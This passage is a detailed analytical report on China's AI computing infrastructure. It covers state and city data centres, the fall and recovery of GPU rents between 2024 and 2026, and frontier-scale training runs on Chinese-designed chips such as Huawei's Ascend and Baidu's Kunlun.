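The official figures are hard to compare over time. A national plan from October 2023, translated by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, set a target of more than 300 EFLOPS by 2025, with AI computing making up 35 per cent, or about 105 EFLOPS. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) reports 1,590 EFLOPS of AI computing at the end of 2025.

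A change of unit may explain part of the fifteenfold difference, although China also built a great deal in those two years. The Beijing Municipal Government defines a data centre's computing power at 32-bit precision, whereas the recent totals use 16-bit. According to Nvidia's specifications, an A100 does 312 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and 19.5 trillion in standard 32-bit arithmetic. Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit figures would therefore multiply the reported computing power of the same A100s by sixteen.

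Estimates of China's total computing power also depend on the counting method. For 2023, CAICT put the total at 230 EFLOPS when it counted facilities and at 435 EFLOPS when it counted the servers that manufacturers had shipped over six years.

The national total also appears to include private companies' machines. When the government surveyed the country's computing capacity in 2025, Shanghai's economy and informatisation commission sent the questionnaire to cloud companies as well as telecom operators. The questionnaire asked for the number of chips at each site and the share made in China, so officials probably know much more about the country's hardware than the published totals show.

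The state can direct only a small share of China's AI capacity. Global Times reports that a national platform monitored 1,129 computing facilities at the end of 2025 but could schedule only 110 EFLOPS, about 7 per cent of the country's total.

Even this 7 per cent would be enough for several frontier runs if it were in one place. Suppose a hundred cities each have a centre of 100 PFLOPS. Together they have 10 EFLOPS, as much as 10,000 H200s, which could finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in about a month. But each centre matches only about 100 H200s and would need nearly eight years to do the run alone. A scheduling platform can send separate jobs to the centres, but it cannot combine them into one cluster.

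The obstacle is the traffic between chips. Chinese operators are installing long-distance links that carry 400 gigabits a second per channel, the same bandwidth that a single chip in DeepSeek-V3's cluster had for exchanging data with other servers. Distance also adds delay. Data takes up to 20 milliseconds to travel between the national hubs, several thousand times the four microseconds reported for Alibaba's cluster in Guangdong.

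Engineers have to limit traffic even inside a single cluster. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), a technical report from China Telecom's Xingchen AGI Lab, explains how the lab did this on Huawei Ascend chips. Each tightly connected group of chips, called a SuperPoD, held a full copy of the model, divided among its chips. The chips in a SuperPoD constantly exchanged pieces of the model, but only corrections to the model travelled over the slower links between SuperPoDs.

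Telecom operators are trying to extend this approach to separate sites. CAICT reports that China Unicom trained a model across 300 kilometres at more than 95 per cent of the speed of a single cluster. China Mobile reached 98 per cent with a 70-billion-parameter model trained across data centres. These trials suggest that an operator could join a few large sites with dedicated links, but they do not show that it could combine hundreds of small centres with different chips. CAICT does not report that anyone has trained a frontier model this way.

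### Vouchers, cheap power and a ban on foreign chips

Cities attract customers to their computing centres with vouchers that cover part of a company's bill for renting chips. If Lantern, the hypothetical developer in Hangzhou, rented $100,000 of chip time with a 30 per cent voucher, it would pay $70,000 and the city would pay the centre the rest. This helps a small company that is adapting an existing model. But a training run of seven million GPU-hours costs $14 million at $2 an hour, and if the city capped its vouchers at $300,000 per company, they would cover only about 2 per cent of that.

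National policy also emphasizes small customers. China Daily reports that the government is experimenting with "computing supermarkets" and "computing banks" to make it easier for small and medium-sized companies to rent capacity.

Cheap electricity attracts data centres to the inland hubs, but it makes little difference to the price of a training run. Green power in Inner Mongolia costs about 0.35 yuan (5 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, according to Xinhua. The chips in a cluster of 10,000 H200s use about 4.9 million kilowatt-hours in 29 days. Cooling and other overheads add about a third at China's very large data centres, which brings the electricity bill to roughly $330,000. Renting the chips for the same period costs $14 million, so even free electricity would save less than 3 per cent.

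Power prices matter much more to a company choosing where to build. A one-gigawatt site running at full load uses nearly 9 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so a discount of 0.1 yuan per kilowatt-hour saves almost 900 million yuan annually. Cheap power also partly offsets the disadvantage of less efficient chips, which use more electricity for the same work.

The government has also reportedly restricted which chips state-funded data centres can use. *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), a Reuters story carried by Free Malaysia Today in November, cites two people familiar with the matter, who said that new data centres that had received any state money must use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove any installed foreign chips and cancel plans to buy more. Global Trade Alert, which tracks trade measures, lists the instruction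 as in force, but it last updated the entry on the day the story appeared, so the entry does not show how strictly officials have applied the instruction since.

This makes new state centres harder for a developer like Moonshot to use. The runs that Moonshot and DeepSeek have described in detail used Nvidia chips, and moving to Ascend means rewriting and retesting much of the training software. A developer that did train in one of these centres would fit only the rental claim.

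### Models trained on state machines

The best evidence of training on state machines comes from published technical reports. The table compares three models that have such reports with one known from official descriptions. The training compute estimates use the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token.

| Model | Developer | Chips | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Type of evidence |
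|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α, 200 billion parameters (2021) | Huawei and Pengcheng Laboratory | 2,048 Ascend 910s, later 1,024 | at most 5 × 10^23 | Technical report |
| TeleChat2, 115 billion parameters (report from 2025) | China Telecom | Up to 6,144 Ascend chips | 6.9 × 10^24 | Technical report |
| Xing 4, 285 billion parameters (2026) | China Telecom | 8,192 Ascend 910Cs | 3.4 × 10^24 if it used 33 trillion tokens | Technical report |
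| Jiutian, 200 billion parameters (by 2025) | China Mobile | About 10,000 Chinese chips | 1.8 × 10^25 if every parameter is active | Official description |

An early example is PanGu-α, which is generally believed to have been trained on Cloud Brain II, the Ascend-based supercomputer of Pengcheng Laboratory, a state research institute in Shenzhen. The technical report is less specific about who owned the machines. In *PanGu-α*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021) describe a cluster of 2,048 Ascend 910s, write that all their jobs ran on ModelArts, Huawei's platform for managing AI work, and thank the laboratory for its support.

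PanGu-α was a frontier model by Chinese standards. Zeng and colleagues believed it was the largest Chinese language model at the time, and it had more parameters than OpenAI's GPT-3. Halfway through training, however, they moved half the chips to other experiments, and they considered the finished model undertrained. A research institute must share its machines among many projects, so it is hard to reserve thousands of chips for one model for months.

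China Telecom's TeleChat models are much stronger evidence that a state company can train on a large scale. The first TeleChat used 640 Nvidia A100s. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes training the later models on a cluster of 8,000 Ascend chips in the Shanghai centre of CTYun, China Telecom's cloud business. Training on 6,144 chips reached 34 per cent utilisation, close to the 35 per cent calculated above for DeepSeek-V3.

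TeleChat2's largest version took about twice as much computing to train as V3, but it isn't twice as good because, like Llama 3.1, it uses all its parameters for every token. Still, it shows that a state-owned cluster with Chinese chips had completed a frontier-scale training run by mid-2025, though not how well Ascend chips train compared with Nvidia's.

Xing 4 is the latest in the same series. Its engineers trained the 285-billion-parameter version on chips from what they call "a large-scale production cluster", and they are now training models with a trillion parameters. They have released only a 29-billion-parameter version, so outsiders cannot yet test whether the larger versions match the best models from DeepSeek or Moonshot.

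Jiutian could be the largest of the four, but its size is the least certain. CAICT reports that China Mobile trained the model on 15 trillion tokens using a cluster of about 10,000 Chinese chips, but does not say how many parameters the model uses per token. If Jiutian used a tenth of its parameters per token, as many recent models do, the training took 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about half as much as V3.

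China Telecom and China Mobile trained these models on clusters they appear to run themselves, so there is no outside customer to check, as with Alibaba and Qwen.

### State companies as investors

In May 2026, China Mobile also joined a $2 billion funding round for the private developer Moonshot, alongside CITIC Private Equity Funds, according to The Next Web. The outlet expected China Mobile to offer Moonshot access to infrastructure, but it did not mention a supply contract or cloud credits, and the round had not formally closed at the time. The investment gives Moonshot a state-owned shareholder but does not show that the company trains its models on state machines.

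China Mobile could become a supplier to Moonshot. China Daily reports that China Mobile's AI data centres have a contracted scale of more than seven gigawatts, and that its general manager, Chen Yangfan, wants to make more strategic investments in AI and chip companies. A deal like Alibaba's, which exchanged shares for computing time, would suit both sides if Moonshot could use the chips. But China Mobile also wants to develop everything from chips to models in China, which may not fit Moonshot's need for Nvidia hardware.

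### A base for frontier training or a service for local industry?

The argument that the state network can support frontier training rests on a few telecom clusters and on government goals. The industry ministry's *Computing Power Infrastructure Enhancement Challenge Campaign* offers subsidies and other support for developing 22 technologies. Its task list includes a platform that the ministry wants by 2026, which would train trillion-parameter models steadily on 10,000 chips for at least 30 days, with at least 95 per cent of the time productive. ByteDance had already reported up to 97 per cent productive time in runs on 9,600 Nvidia chips, so the state was trying to catch up with a private company.

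Most state centres are far too small to pre-train frontier models. CAICT concludes that pre-training a model with hundreds of billions of parameters needs a high-end cluster of about 10,000 chips. It considers centres of around 100 PFLOPS suited to inference and to fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a particular task. It also acknowledges that usage varies widely between centres and that local centres led by state companies, in particular, have yet to prove their value.

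Most of the customers CAICT lists are local. Dalian's centre has served 174 research teams and 55 companies, and Hangzhou's has served more than 500 local companies and schools, some of which adapt small versions of DeepSeek's models. A centre in Lichuan, a small city in Hubei, runs models from DeepSeek and the Chinese company iFlytek for tourism, schools, hospitals and local government. It filled more than 80 per cent of its capacity within three months, so a centre can be busy without training a new large model.

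City platforms that resell computing capacity could in theory give start-ups access to more chips. Wuxi's platform combines 3,555 PFLOPS from 20 centres and had sold 23.99 million yuan of computing to 17 companies by late 2025. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would pay for about 1.7 million GPU-hours, less than two thirds of what DeepSeek used to train V3. Shanghai's platform is about five times as large, but it also lists capacity from Alibaba, Baidu and other private companies, so a start-up that books through it may still end up using a private company's machines.

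The second view therefore fits the city computing centres much better, and the first applies mainly to the telecom operators' own models. None of the training runs that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or ByteDance have described in detail took place on a cluster known to belong to the state. Even with more capacity, that would change only if the operators reserved thousands of chips in one place for an outside developer and the developer was willing to train on Chinese chips.

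## Why did Chinese GPU rents fall in 2024 and 2025, and what came after?

Much of the computing capacity that opened in China after 2023 has owners other than the big internet companies and telecom operators. These owners rent it out on an open market, where a developer without an investor like Alibaba can look for chips. Rents on this market fell by more than half in 2024, and by early 2025 many new data centres were empty. By the summer of 2026 the market was short of chips again.

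### Who built the data centres, and who rented them

The building boom began in spring 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. Sixth Tone's *Can China’s Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?* reports that companies and local governments announced more than 500 projects at the boom's height, from late 2023 to early 2024. EMARKETER puts the number in operation at more than 150.

Many of the builders were new to the business. MIT Technology Review (2025) interviewed Xiao Li, a property contractor who became a data-centre project manager in 2023. Traders in Li's circle offered Nvidia chips over WeChat, many of them smuggled, and an H100 could cost up to 200,000 yuan ($28,000). According to EMARKETER, some operators built data centres to get subsidised electricity or state-backed loans and never meant to serve AI customers.

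At first, AI companies usually rented several servers on a yearly contract. By late 2024 some centres let customers rent a few chips for a few hours, according to KrASIA's *Nvidia GPU rentals drop sharply, but experts say no cause for panic*, based on reporting by the Chinese outlet 36Kr.

Manufacturers have also become middlemen. Hec Technology, a supplier of electronics and materials in Guangdong, set up a computing unit in April 2026. According to Yicai's *China's Hec Tech Pens Second Big AI Computing Services Deal* (2026), the client specifies the servers, and Hec buys, tests and installs them. Once the client accepts the system, Hec leases it to the client and maintains it.

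By July Hec had signed three contracts worth more than 10 billion yuan each, the latest for up to 15 billion, according to Yicai's *China's Hec Tech Jumps After Landing Another Computing Services Deal* (2026). At the average Chinese rent in November 2026, 15 billion yuan would rent about 21,000 H100s for five years. Hec described the latest client only as a new corporate customer, so outsiders cannot tell whether a frontier developer is using the machines.

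### How far rents fell

In March 2025 MIT Technology Review reported that the monthly rent for a server with eight H100s had fallen to 75,000 yuan from a peak of about 180,000. TechSpot converts these rents to about $10,300 and $25,100. Eight GPUs running nonstop for 30 days supply 5,760 GPU-hours, so the rent fell from about 31 yuan ($4.36) per GPU-hour to 13 yuan ($1.80). The lower price is close to the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed when it estimated V3's training cost.

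KrASIA confirms both rents, giving 120,000 to 180,000 yuan a month for early 2024 and about 75,000 ten months later. It calls these rents per card, which must be a mistake, because at 75,000 yuan a month per card, an owner would earn back even the black-market price of an H100 in less than three months.

KrASIA's article dates from late 2024, since it describes Nvidia's GB200 as due in the last quarter of that year or in early 2025. So rents had fallen to 75,000 yuan before the end of 2024, and they were no lower in March 2025. Most reports of a crash were published after rents had fallen.

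Older chips were also cheap to rent. *Nvidia's AI GPUs are cheaper to rent in China*, published by Tom's Hardware in 2024, reported that a server with eight A100s cost $6 an hour there, or 75 cents per GPU-hour. This was about 40 per cent less than in the United States, and the article attributed the difference to the plentiful supply of smuggled chips in China.

### Why rents fell

The first cause was building ahead of demand. KrASIA describes a Chinese habit of building huge computing centres and then looking for applications to fill them, whereas companies abroad tended to build for customers they already had. Chinese buyers also hoarded H100s, which reached the country through Hong Kong and Singapore.

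At the peak rent, eight H100s bought for 200,000 yuan each would have paid for themselves in nine months. At 75,000 yuan a month, they would have taken 21 months, even if they were always rented out and had no other costs. One of 36Kr's sources estimated that a whole H100 centre could need more than five years to break even. TechSpot reports that some operators preferred to leave their sites empty rather than run them at a loss.

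Poor design and, to a lesser extent, remote locations made the surplus harder to rent out. EMARKETER reports that inexperienced builders produced centres badly suited to real AI work. Many were in remote areas with cheap land and power. Remoteness is a less serious problem than slow networks inside a centre, which limit how many chips can work on one model. TechSpot describes remoteness as a handicap for inference because users want quick answers, but the delay between distant hubs is tiny compared with the many seconds a reasoning model often takes to answer, and DeepSeek plans to run inference in Inner Mongolia.

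Demand for pre-training was also shrinking. Sixth Tone cites the Chinese newspaper Economic Observer, which found that only 10 per cent of the 144 companies that registered language models in 2024 (about 14) were still investing in large-scale training. The others mostly adapted existing models, which takes far less computing. KrASIA's sources had noticed the decline in pre-training before the end of 2024, and demand for inference was not yet growing fast enough to replace it.

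Rents had already fallen to 75,000 yuan when DeepSeek released R1, a cheap reasoning model that anyone could download and run, in January 2025. R1 therefore cannot have caused the fall, although many accounts also blame it. It gave companies another reason to stop training their own models and spend their money on inference, but at most this helped keep rents low in the following months.

Rents fell partly because chips normally lose value as they age. An industry veteran told 36Kr that rents for a typical chip fall by about 80 per cent over five years. At a steady rate, that is a fall of about 24 per cent in ten months, but H100 rents fell by 38 to 58 per cent. Some customers were also waiting for the GB200, which they expected to make computing cheaper.

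### How many chips were idle?

The best-known estimate is that up to 80 per cent of China's newly built computing capacity was unused. AIwire's *China’s Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) traces this figure to Chinese news outlets cited by MIT Technology Review, which also interviewed contractors, project managers and an executive at a GPU server company. Those interviews support the claim that many sites were empty, but they cannot establish a national percentage. The estimate is an upper limit for new capacity only, so it does not mean that four fifths of all Chinese AI chips were idle.

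China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, set a more modest goal of having at least 60 per cent of the country's data centres online by the end of 2025, according to Sixth Tone. This suggests that officials saw a large problem, but the target doesn't show how many data centres were actually online, and it covers ordinary data centres as well as those with AI chips.

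"Idle" can also mean several things. Zheng Zheng, an executive at a Shanghai network company, distinguishes between equipment that is installed, allocated to a customer, or doing useful work, according to Yicai's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*. Suppose a centre has room for 1,000 GPUs. The owner has installed 600, customers rent 400 of these, and 200 are running useful jobs. The centre is 40, 60 or 80 per cent idle, depending on the definition. The 80 per cent estimate does not come with a definition.

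### Why training compute was scarce at the same time

Idle chips were of little use to a developer that needed a large cluster because they were spread over many sites with different owners. Zheng told a conference in November 2026 that "surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time". Zheng blamed the different needs of training and inference, capacity that sits idle at off-peak hours, and cheap power in places without customers.

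This is a serious problem for training because the blocks of GPUs on offer are small. Shanghai Metals Market (SMM), which reports metal prices, began tracking GPU rents in July 2026. SMM's *Two buyers each seek 128 H100 units; suppliers question authenticity* (2026) describes two buyers who each wanted 128 eight-GPU servers, or 1,024 chips. A computing provider said no single supplier could deliver that many in one cluster. The largest blocks SMM mentioned had 64 servers, or 512 chips.

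Twenty such blocks would hold about 10,000 chips, enough to finish a training run of 10^25 FLOP in a month if they could work as one cluster. Like the small city centres, they cannot, and one block alone would need about 19 months. Twenty owners could therefore all have idle machines while a frontier developer found nothing it could use.

SMM suspected that the two orders overstated real demand, partly because 128 servers are far more than a company needs to run DeepSeek's V4-Pro. That comparison applies only to inference, and a buyer training a model could easily have needed all 1,024 chips.

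### The shortage of 2026

Inference absorbed much of the surplus. Gasgoo's *Not Hype, the Compute Shortage Is Real* reports that ByteDance's Doubao models were processing over 120 trillion tokens a day by March 2026, a thousand times as many as at launch. MiniMax's usage grew several-fold in two months because of OpenClaw, an AI agent that calls models repeatedly as it works.

Developers began to ration access. In January Zhipu cut daily sales of its coding subscription to 20 per cent of their previous level. In April MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu all had overloads or interruptions, according to *Kimi K3爆火引发“算力荒”* (雷达财经, 2026), which draws on Caixin's reporting.

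The clearest sign of the shortage came from Moonshot, which stopped selling new subscriptions on 19 July, three days after releasing Kimi K3, and reserved its capacity for existing customers. Shen reports that demand over the previous 48 hours had nearly reached the limit of Moonshot's machines, and that the company promised to reopen subscriptions in batches as it added machines.

This was a shortage of inference capacity, so it does not show that Moonshot lacked chips for training, though the two uses compete for the same machines. Small, scattered lots of GPUs would not have solved the shortage, because each working copy of K3 needs at least three eight-GPU H100 servers with fast links between them. Even at 4 bits each, the model's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, more than the memory of two such servers.

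Rents rose too, though the size of the increase depends on the starting point. *AI算力持续短缺 算力租赁行业量价齐升* (中财网, 2026), a market brief that cites brokers' research, reports that the monthly rent for an H100 server in the Beijing region rose 48 per cent, from 65,000 yuan in June to 96,000 in November. But SMM found most sellers asking 75,000 to 80,000 yuan in early July, while one regional operator bid 65,000 to 68,000. If the June figure was also a bid, the actual rise was probably between 20 and 28 per cent.

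| Date | Monthly rent for eight H100s (yuan) | Rent per GPU-hour (yuan) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 120,000–180,000 | 21–31 | KrASIA |
| Late 2024 | about 75,000 | 13 | KrASIA |
| March 2025 | 75,000 | 13 | TechSpot |
| July 2026 | 75,000–80,000 | 13–14 | SMM |
| November 2026 | 96,000 (Beijing region) | 17 | 中财网 |

SMM's own index supports the November figure. Yicai's *Shanghai Metals Market Launches Computing Power Rental Price Index* reports that it stood at 16.535 yuan per GPU-hour on 20 November. The index converts several chips, including Huawei's Ascend 910B, into H100 equivalents. At about $2.50, including tax, it is higher than the $1.80 of March 2025 but far below the peak of early 2024.

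Better chips were scarcer. SMM's *H200 price rises to 140,000 yuan/month* (2026) put the August rent for an H200 server at 24 yuan per GPU-hour, nearly twice the H100 rate at the time. The H200's extra memory makes it valuable for serving large models.

### Signs of a new fall abroad

Prices outside China had followed a similar path. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. In mid-November, Nvidia told investors that customers renewing long leases on Hopper chips were paying up to twice as much as before (张, 2026, *英伟达GPU租赁价格上涨，摩尔、寒武纪、壁仞等国产算力股走强*).

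Within two weeks, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. Contract rents for Nvidia's B300 and GB300 chips fell by 10 per cent in November, according to SemiAnalysis figures in 金融界's *SemiAnalysis称英伟达B300、GB300租赁合同价11月环比降10%，马斯克称算力市场已分为两个定价体系* (2026).

Elon Musk replied that, within this average, rents were still rising sharply for large clusters with fast links but falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips that did not need fast networks. Musk's company SpaceX rents out part of its own large cluster, so he gains if customers believe this. But such a split is what one would expect if training needs large blocks and small owners have overbuilt again.

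Chinese developers may not benefit much from lower rents abroad, because a US rule on remote access that took effect in November restricts their rentals there. 快科技's *GPU现货积压，租金跌超30%！中国公司合法远程租用位于他国英伟达芯片被堵死* (2026) cites an industry estimate that legal rentals abroad could meet up to a quarter of China's demand for AI computing. The rule could leave chips abroad unrented and send their former Chinese customers back to the domestic market.

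### What a small developer can rent today

Suppose Lantern, the hypothetical developer in Hangzhou, wants to repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run of 2.8 million GPU-hours. At SMM's November price, the GPU time would cost about 46 million yuan ($7 million), which a well-funded start-up could afford.

Finding the machines would be harder. Lantern would need 256 servers in one cluster to finish in 57 days, as DeepSeek could. That is twice as many as each buyer wanted in July and four times the largest block SMM mentioned. With 64 servers, the run would take about seven and a half months.

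The length of the lease could cost Lantern even more than the scarcity. SMM reported a one-year minimum lease for a single H100 server in August, and owners of small and medium H100 clusters have sought three-year contracts. Renting all 256 servers for a year at 96,000 yuan a month each would cost Lantern about 295 million yuan, more than six times the price of the hours it needed. It could sublet the servers after the run, but it would have to find tenants and bear the risk of falling rents.

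Chinese chips are easier to get. SMM's *Huawei 910B2 Exit Dilemma* describes a buyer's market for the 910B2 in July 2026, with rent at 13,500 yuan a month, probably for a whole server. Alibaba Cloud has rented out supernodes of its own M890 chips by the hour since August, but only to users in China, according to TechRadar's *Rent a supernode by the hour*. One supernode has 64 chips, which is enough for experiments or for adapting a finished model but far too few for V3's training run. Lantern would also have to make its training software work on the new chips.

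Lantern's most realistic way to get a large Nvidia cluster is therefore a private deal with a big cloud company or a middleman like Hec. Both prefer customers that can commit very large sums, so Lantern would probably have to offer shares, as Moonshot did.

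## What has been trained on Chinese-made chips?

Most of the models described so far were trained on Nvidia chips, whoever owned or ran the machines. The clearest exceptions come from companies that design their own AI chips. Baidu, the search company that develops the ERNIE models, designs Kunlun chips, and Huawei designs Ascend chips. When either company trains a model on its own chips in its own data centre, all three claims about frontier training are false, because the company rents nothing, no Western company runs the machines, and the chips are not of Western design.

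"Chinese-made" is a loose term for these chips, because foreign factories often manufacture Chinese designs. Samsung made the first Kunlun, according to The Fast Mode's *Samsung, Baidu to Start Production of New Leading-Edge AI Chip*, and TSMC has made Ascend dies for Huawei. An AI-generated summary attached to Caixin's *Baidu Unveils Ambitious AI Chip Roadmap* (2025) suggests that Kunlun had not moved entirely to Chinese suppliers by November 2025.

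### Baidu's Kunlun clusters

Baidu first used its Kunlun chips to run models and used Nvidia hardware for training. AIwire (2021) reports that Baidu had made more than 20,000 first-generation Kunlun chips by August 2021 for its search engine, smart assistants and cloud business. *ERNIE 3.0*, a paper from the same year, describes a 10-billion-parameter model trained on 384 Nvidia V100s. Baidu trained the first version of ERNIE Bot, its ChatGPT competitor, on a GPU cluster that it completed in April 2022 and whose network it designed with Nvidia, according to Baidu Intelligent Cloud's *How Baidu’s High‑Performance GPU Cluster Powers the Next Generation of Large‑Scale AI*.

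Baidu's third-generation Kunlunxin chip, the P800, is the first that looks suitable for training large models. TechInsights' *Baidu Kunlunxin P800 AI Accelerator Processor Floorplan Analysis* (2026) puts its peak speed at 345 trillion 16-bit operations a second, compared with 128 trillion for the second generation. The P800 is about as fast as Nvidia's A100 or Huawei's Ascend 910B, and about a third as fast as Nvidia's H200.

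In April 2025 Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, announced that the company had switched on a cluster of 30,000 Kunlun P800 chips (TMTPost, *Baidu Activates Kunlun Chip Cluster Capable of Training DeepSeek-Like AI Models*, 2025). Li said it could train a DeepSeek-like model with hundreds of billions of parameters, or let a thousand customers fine-tune smaller models at the same time (Samaa TV, *China's Baidu says its Kunlun chip cluster can train DeepSeek-like models*).

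Li was right on paper. Thirty thousand P800s have the same peak speed as about 10,500 H200s. If they all ran one job at 35 per cent utilisation, they could repeat DeepSeek-V3's pre-training in about 11 days and finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in about a month.

But Li was describing what the cluster could do, and Baidu seems to have used it mainly for inference. According to the timeline in Caixin's AI-generated summary, most of Baidu's inference began running on the cluster in April 2025. The timeline also mentions a 5,000-card P800 cluster that trained a multimodal model (one that handles images as well as text) and had grown to more than 10,000 cards by November. The model was probably Qianfan-VL, which Baidu released that September. At 35 per cent utilisation, even 5,000 P800s could match V3's pre-training in about two months.

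### Which ERNIE models trained on Kunlun?

Baidu's mid-2025 technical report on ERNIE 4.5 describes pre-training on Nvidia H800s. Baidu later published instructions for customers who wanted to adapt the finished model on its own Kunlun P800 chips. So Baidu was promoting a cluster of its own chips for training while its newest flagship had been pre-trained on Nvidia's.

The next flagship, ERNIE 5.0, was probably trained on Nvidia chips too. *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (ERNIE Team, 2026) describes a model with about a trillion parameters that uses less than 3 per cent of them for each token. The report does not name the training chips, but the engineers manage memory through CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and move data between servers with DeepEP, a library that DeepSeek wrote for Nvidia GPUs. They do much of the arithmetic at 8 bits, as DeepSeek did on its Nvidia H800s. They also write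 that they built on the infrastructure for ERNIE 4.5.

Baidu could have adapted any one of these tools to Kunlun, so none of them is conclusive on its own. Together they make Nvidia chips of the Hopper generation or later by far the most likely hardware. The team built the training system on PaddlePaddle, Baidu's software framework, but that doesn't help identify the chips because PaddlePaddle runs on both Nvidia and Kunlun.

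Details in the report also imply a minimum cluster size. The engineers divided the model into 12 consecutive stages and spread the experts in each stage over 64 chips, so the main model required at least 768 chips. The real number was probably several times higher, since developers usually run many copies of such an arrangement at once.

Shen Dou, the head of Baidu's cloud business, told the company's 2026 developer conference that an all-Chinese Kunlun cluster had completed training of an "important version" of ERNIE 5.1, according to Coinlive, which relays the Chinese financial news service Jin10. Shen reported an effective training rate of 97 per cent, presumably the share of time in which the machines did useful work. That would match ByteDance's best figure on Nvidia chips.

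Shen also said that clusters of 10,000 chips kept more than 85 per cent of ideal scaling. If 1,000 chips process a billion tokens in an hour, 10,000 would process more than 8.5 billion, compared with the ideal 10 billion. The figure is hard to judge without knowing the size of the smaller cluster in the comparison.

The "important version" could be a small version of the model, and "training" could mean post-training. Baidu's engineers also trained a family of smaller models inside ERNIE 5.0, so that later work could start from any of them without new pre-training. If Baidu built ERNIE 5.1 from one of these, it could have done most of the training on Nvidia chips and finished it on Kunlun. Shen's statement is therefore decent evidence that P800 clusters can run long training jobs, but weak evidence that Baidu has pre-trained a flagship model on them from scratch.

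Baidu previewed ERNIE 5.5 Flash, a model with 280 billion parameters, in November 2026. At the same event, it said its Kunlun chips had helped cut another new model's inference cost by more than 30 per cent, according to 北京商报's *百度要建AI新工厂* (2026). Li said there that inference would be the main source of long-term growth for AI chips.

### What Kunlunxin's listing has revealed

Baidu's chip subsidiary, Kunlunxin, is preparing to list in Hong Kong, which should eventually produce better evidence than conference speeches. But it filed its application confidentially on 1 January 2026, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Chip Unit Kunlunxin Files for Hong Kong IPO* (2026), so its figures reached the public only through leaks and analysts. In August, Baidu's executives said the listing was still in progress (第一财经).

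Kunlunxin's 2025 revenue was expected to exceed 3.5 billion yuan, according to investment materials seen by Reuters and cited in The Standard's *Baidu's Kunlunxin valued at close to 23 billion eyes Hong Kong IPO*. The research firm IDC counted 116,000 Kunlun cards shipped in China that year, according to 降噪NoNoise's *昆仑芯为何需要一场「带货式」IPO？* (2026). That works out to about 30,000 yuan ($4,200) per card, whereas an H100 once cost up to 200,000 yuan on the Chinese black market. Either many of the cards were cheaper models meant for inference, or Baidu pays its own subsidiary low prices. If many were inference cards, the shipment count overstates the training capacity Kunlunxin supplied.

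Customers other than Baidu provided about 40 per cent of Kunlunxin's revenue in 2025 according to investment bank figures cited by 降噪NoNoise, and over 50 per cent according to a report cited by TrendForce.

Kunlunxin has also asked investors in the share sale to buy chips worth three to seven times as much as the shares they want, according to a report by The Information cited in The Straits Times' *Baidu’s AI chip unit Kunlunxin targets $64.6 billion Hong Kong IPO* (2026). If Lantern, the hypothetical developer in Hangzhou, wanted $10 million of shares, it would be asked to order $30 million to $70 million of chips. One chip investor told 降噪NoNoise that the request was not binding. Still, sales made on such terms would be weak evidence that customers find the chips good for training, because some would be buying them to get the shares.

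### How Huawei trained Pangu Ultra

Huawei has published a much fuller account of training on Ascend. *Pangu Ultra* (Huawei's Pangu Team, 2025) describes a 135-billion-parameter model that the team pre-trained on 13.2 trillion tokens, using 8,192 Ascend chips with 64 gigabytes of memory each. The model is dense, so it uses all its parameters for every token. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, pre-training took about 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP. This is more than three times the figure for DeepSeek-V3 and slightly more than the estimate for V4-Pro, which came out a year later.

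The team achieved more than 52 per cent utilisation. If the chips were about as fast as the 910B, the run took roughly twelve weeks.

Much of the work went into keeping the chips busy. Each group of eight servers holds one copy of the model, with its 94 layers divided in order among the servers. The eight chips in each server share the arithmetic for that server's layers. The 8,192 chips form 128 of these groups, each working on different text. Text passes through a group's servers in order, so the last servers are idle at the start of each training step and the first ones are idle at the end.

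For most of the run, each copy of the model handled 16 sequences of text per step. Each server was therefore busy for 16 turns and idle for 7, or about 30 per cent of the time. The engineers split each server's share of the model into six slices, which made each turn one-sixth as long. Each server was still idle for 7 turns but was now busy for 96, so its idle time fell to 6.8 per cent.

This and other balancing brought utilisation to about 43 per cent. The rest of the gain came mainly from software written for Ascend, which merges small operations into larger ones and lets chips exchange results while they calculate. The team built on Megatron, Nvidia's open-source training software, so the run still depended on some American code.

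The team also reports that the run had no loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in a model's errors that can ruin weeks of training. It attributes this to changes in the model's design. In a test with a smaller model, spikes occurred with the usual design but not with the new one. The new design would presumably help on Nvidia chips too, so the lack of spikes is weak evidence of how stable Ascend hardware is.

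Huawei sells Ascend chips, so it has a commercial interest in showing that they can train large models. According to the report, the model and the training system will be available to Huawei's commercial customers. The account is still credible because the team gives enough detail for others to check it, and the waiting times follow from the disclosed numbers.

Pangu Ultra's training run is more impressive than the model itself. In the team's own tests before post-training, the model beat DeepSeek's V3 on most Chinese tasks but trailed it on mathematics and programming, although its training took three times as much computing. It needed the extra computing because of its dense design. DeepSeek and Moonshot use sparse models, which send each token to only a few experts. Sparse models achieve more with each operation but need more traffic between chips.

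Huawei's attempt at a sparse model shows how much this traffic lowers utilisation on Ascend. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes training a 718-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30 per cent utilisation. The engineers chose the model's dimensions by simulating the hardware first, to avoid expensive experiments on it. They report performance comparable to DeepSeek's R1. Their utilisation is well below Pangu Ultra's 52 per cent but not far below the 35 per cent calculated for V3 on H800s, so a sparse model can be trained on Ascend, though it takes more chips or more time.

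### Why inference is easier than training on these chips

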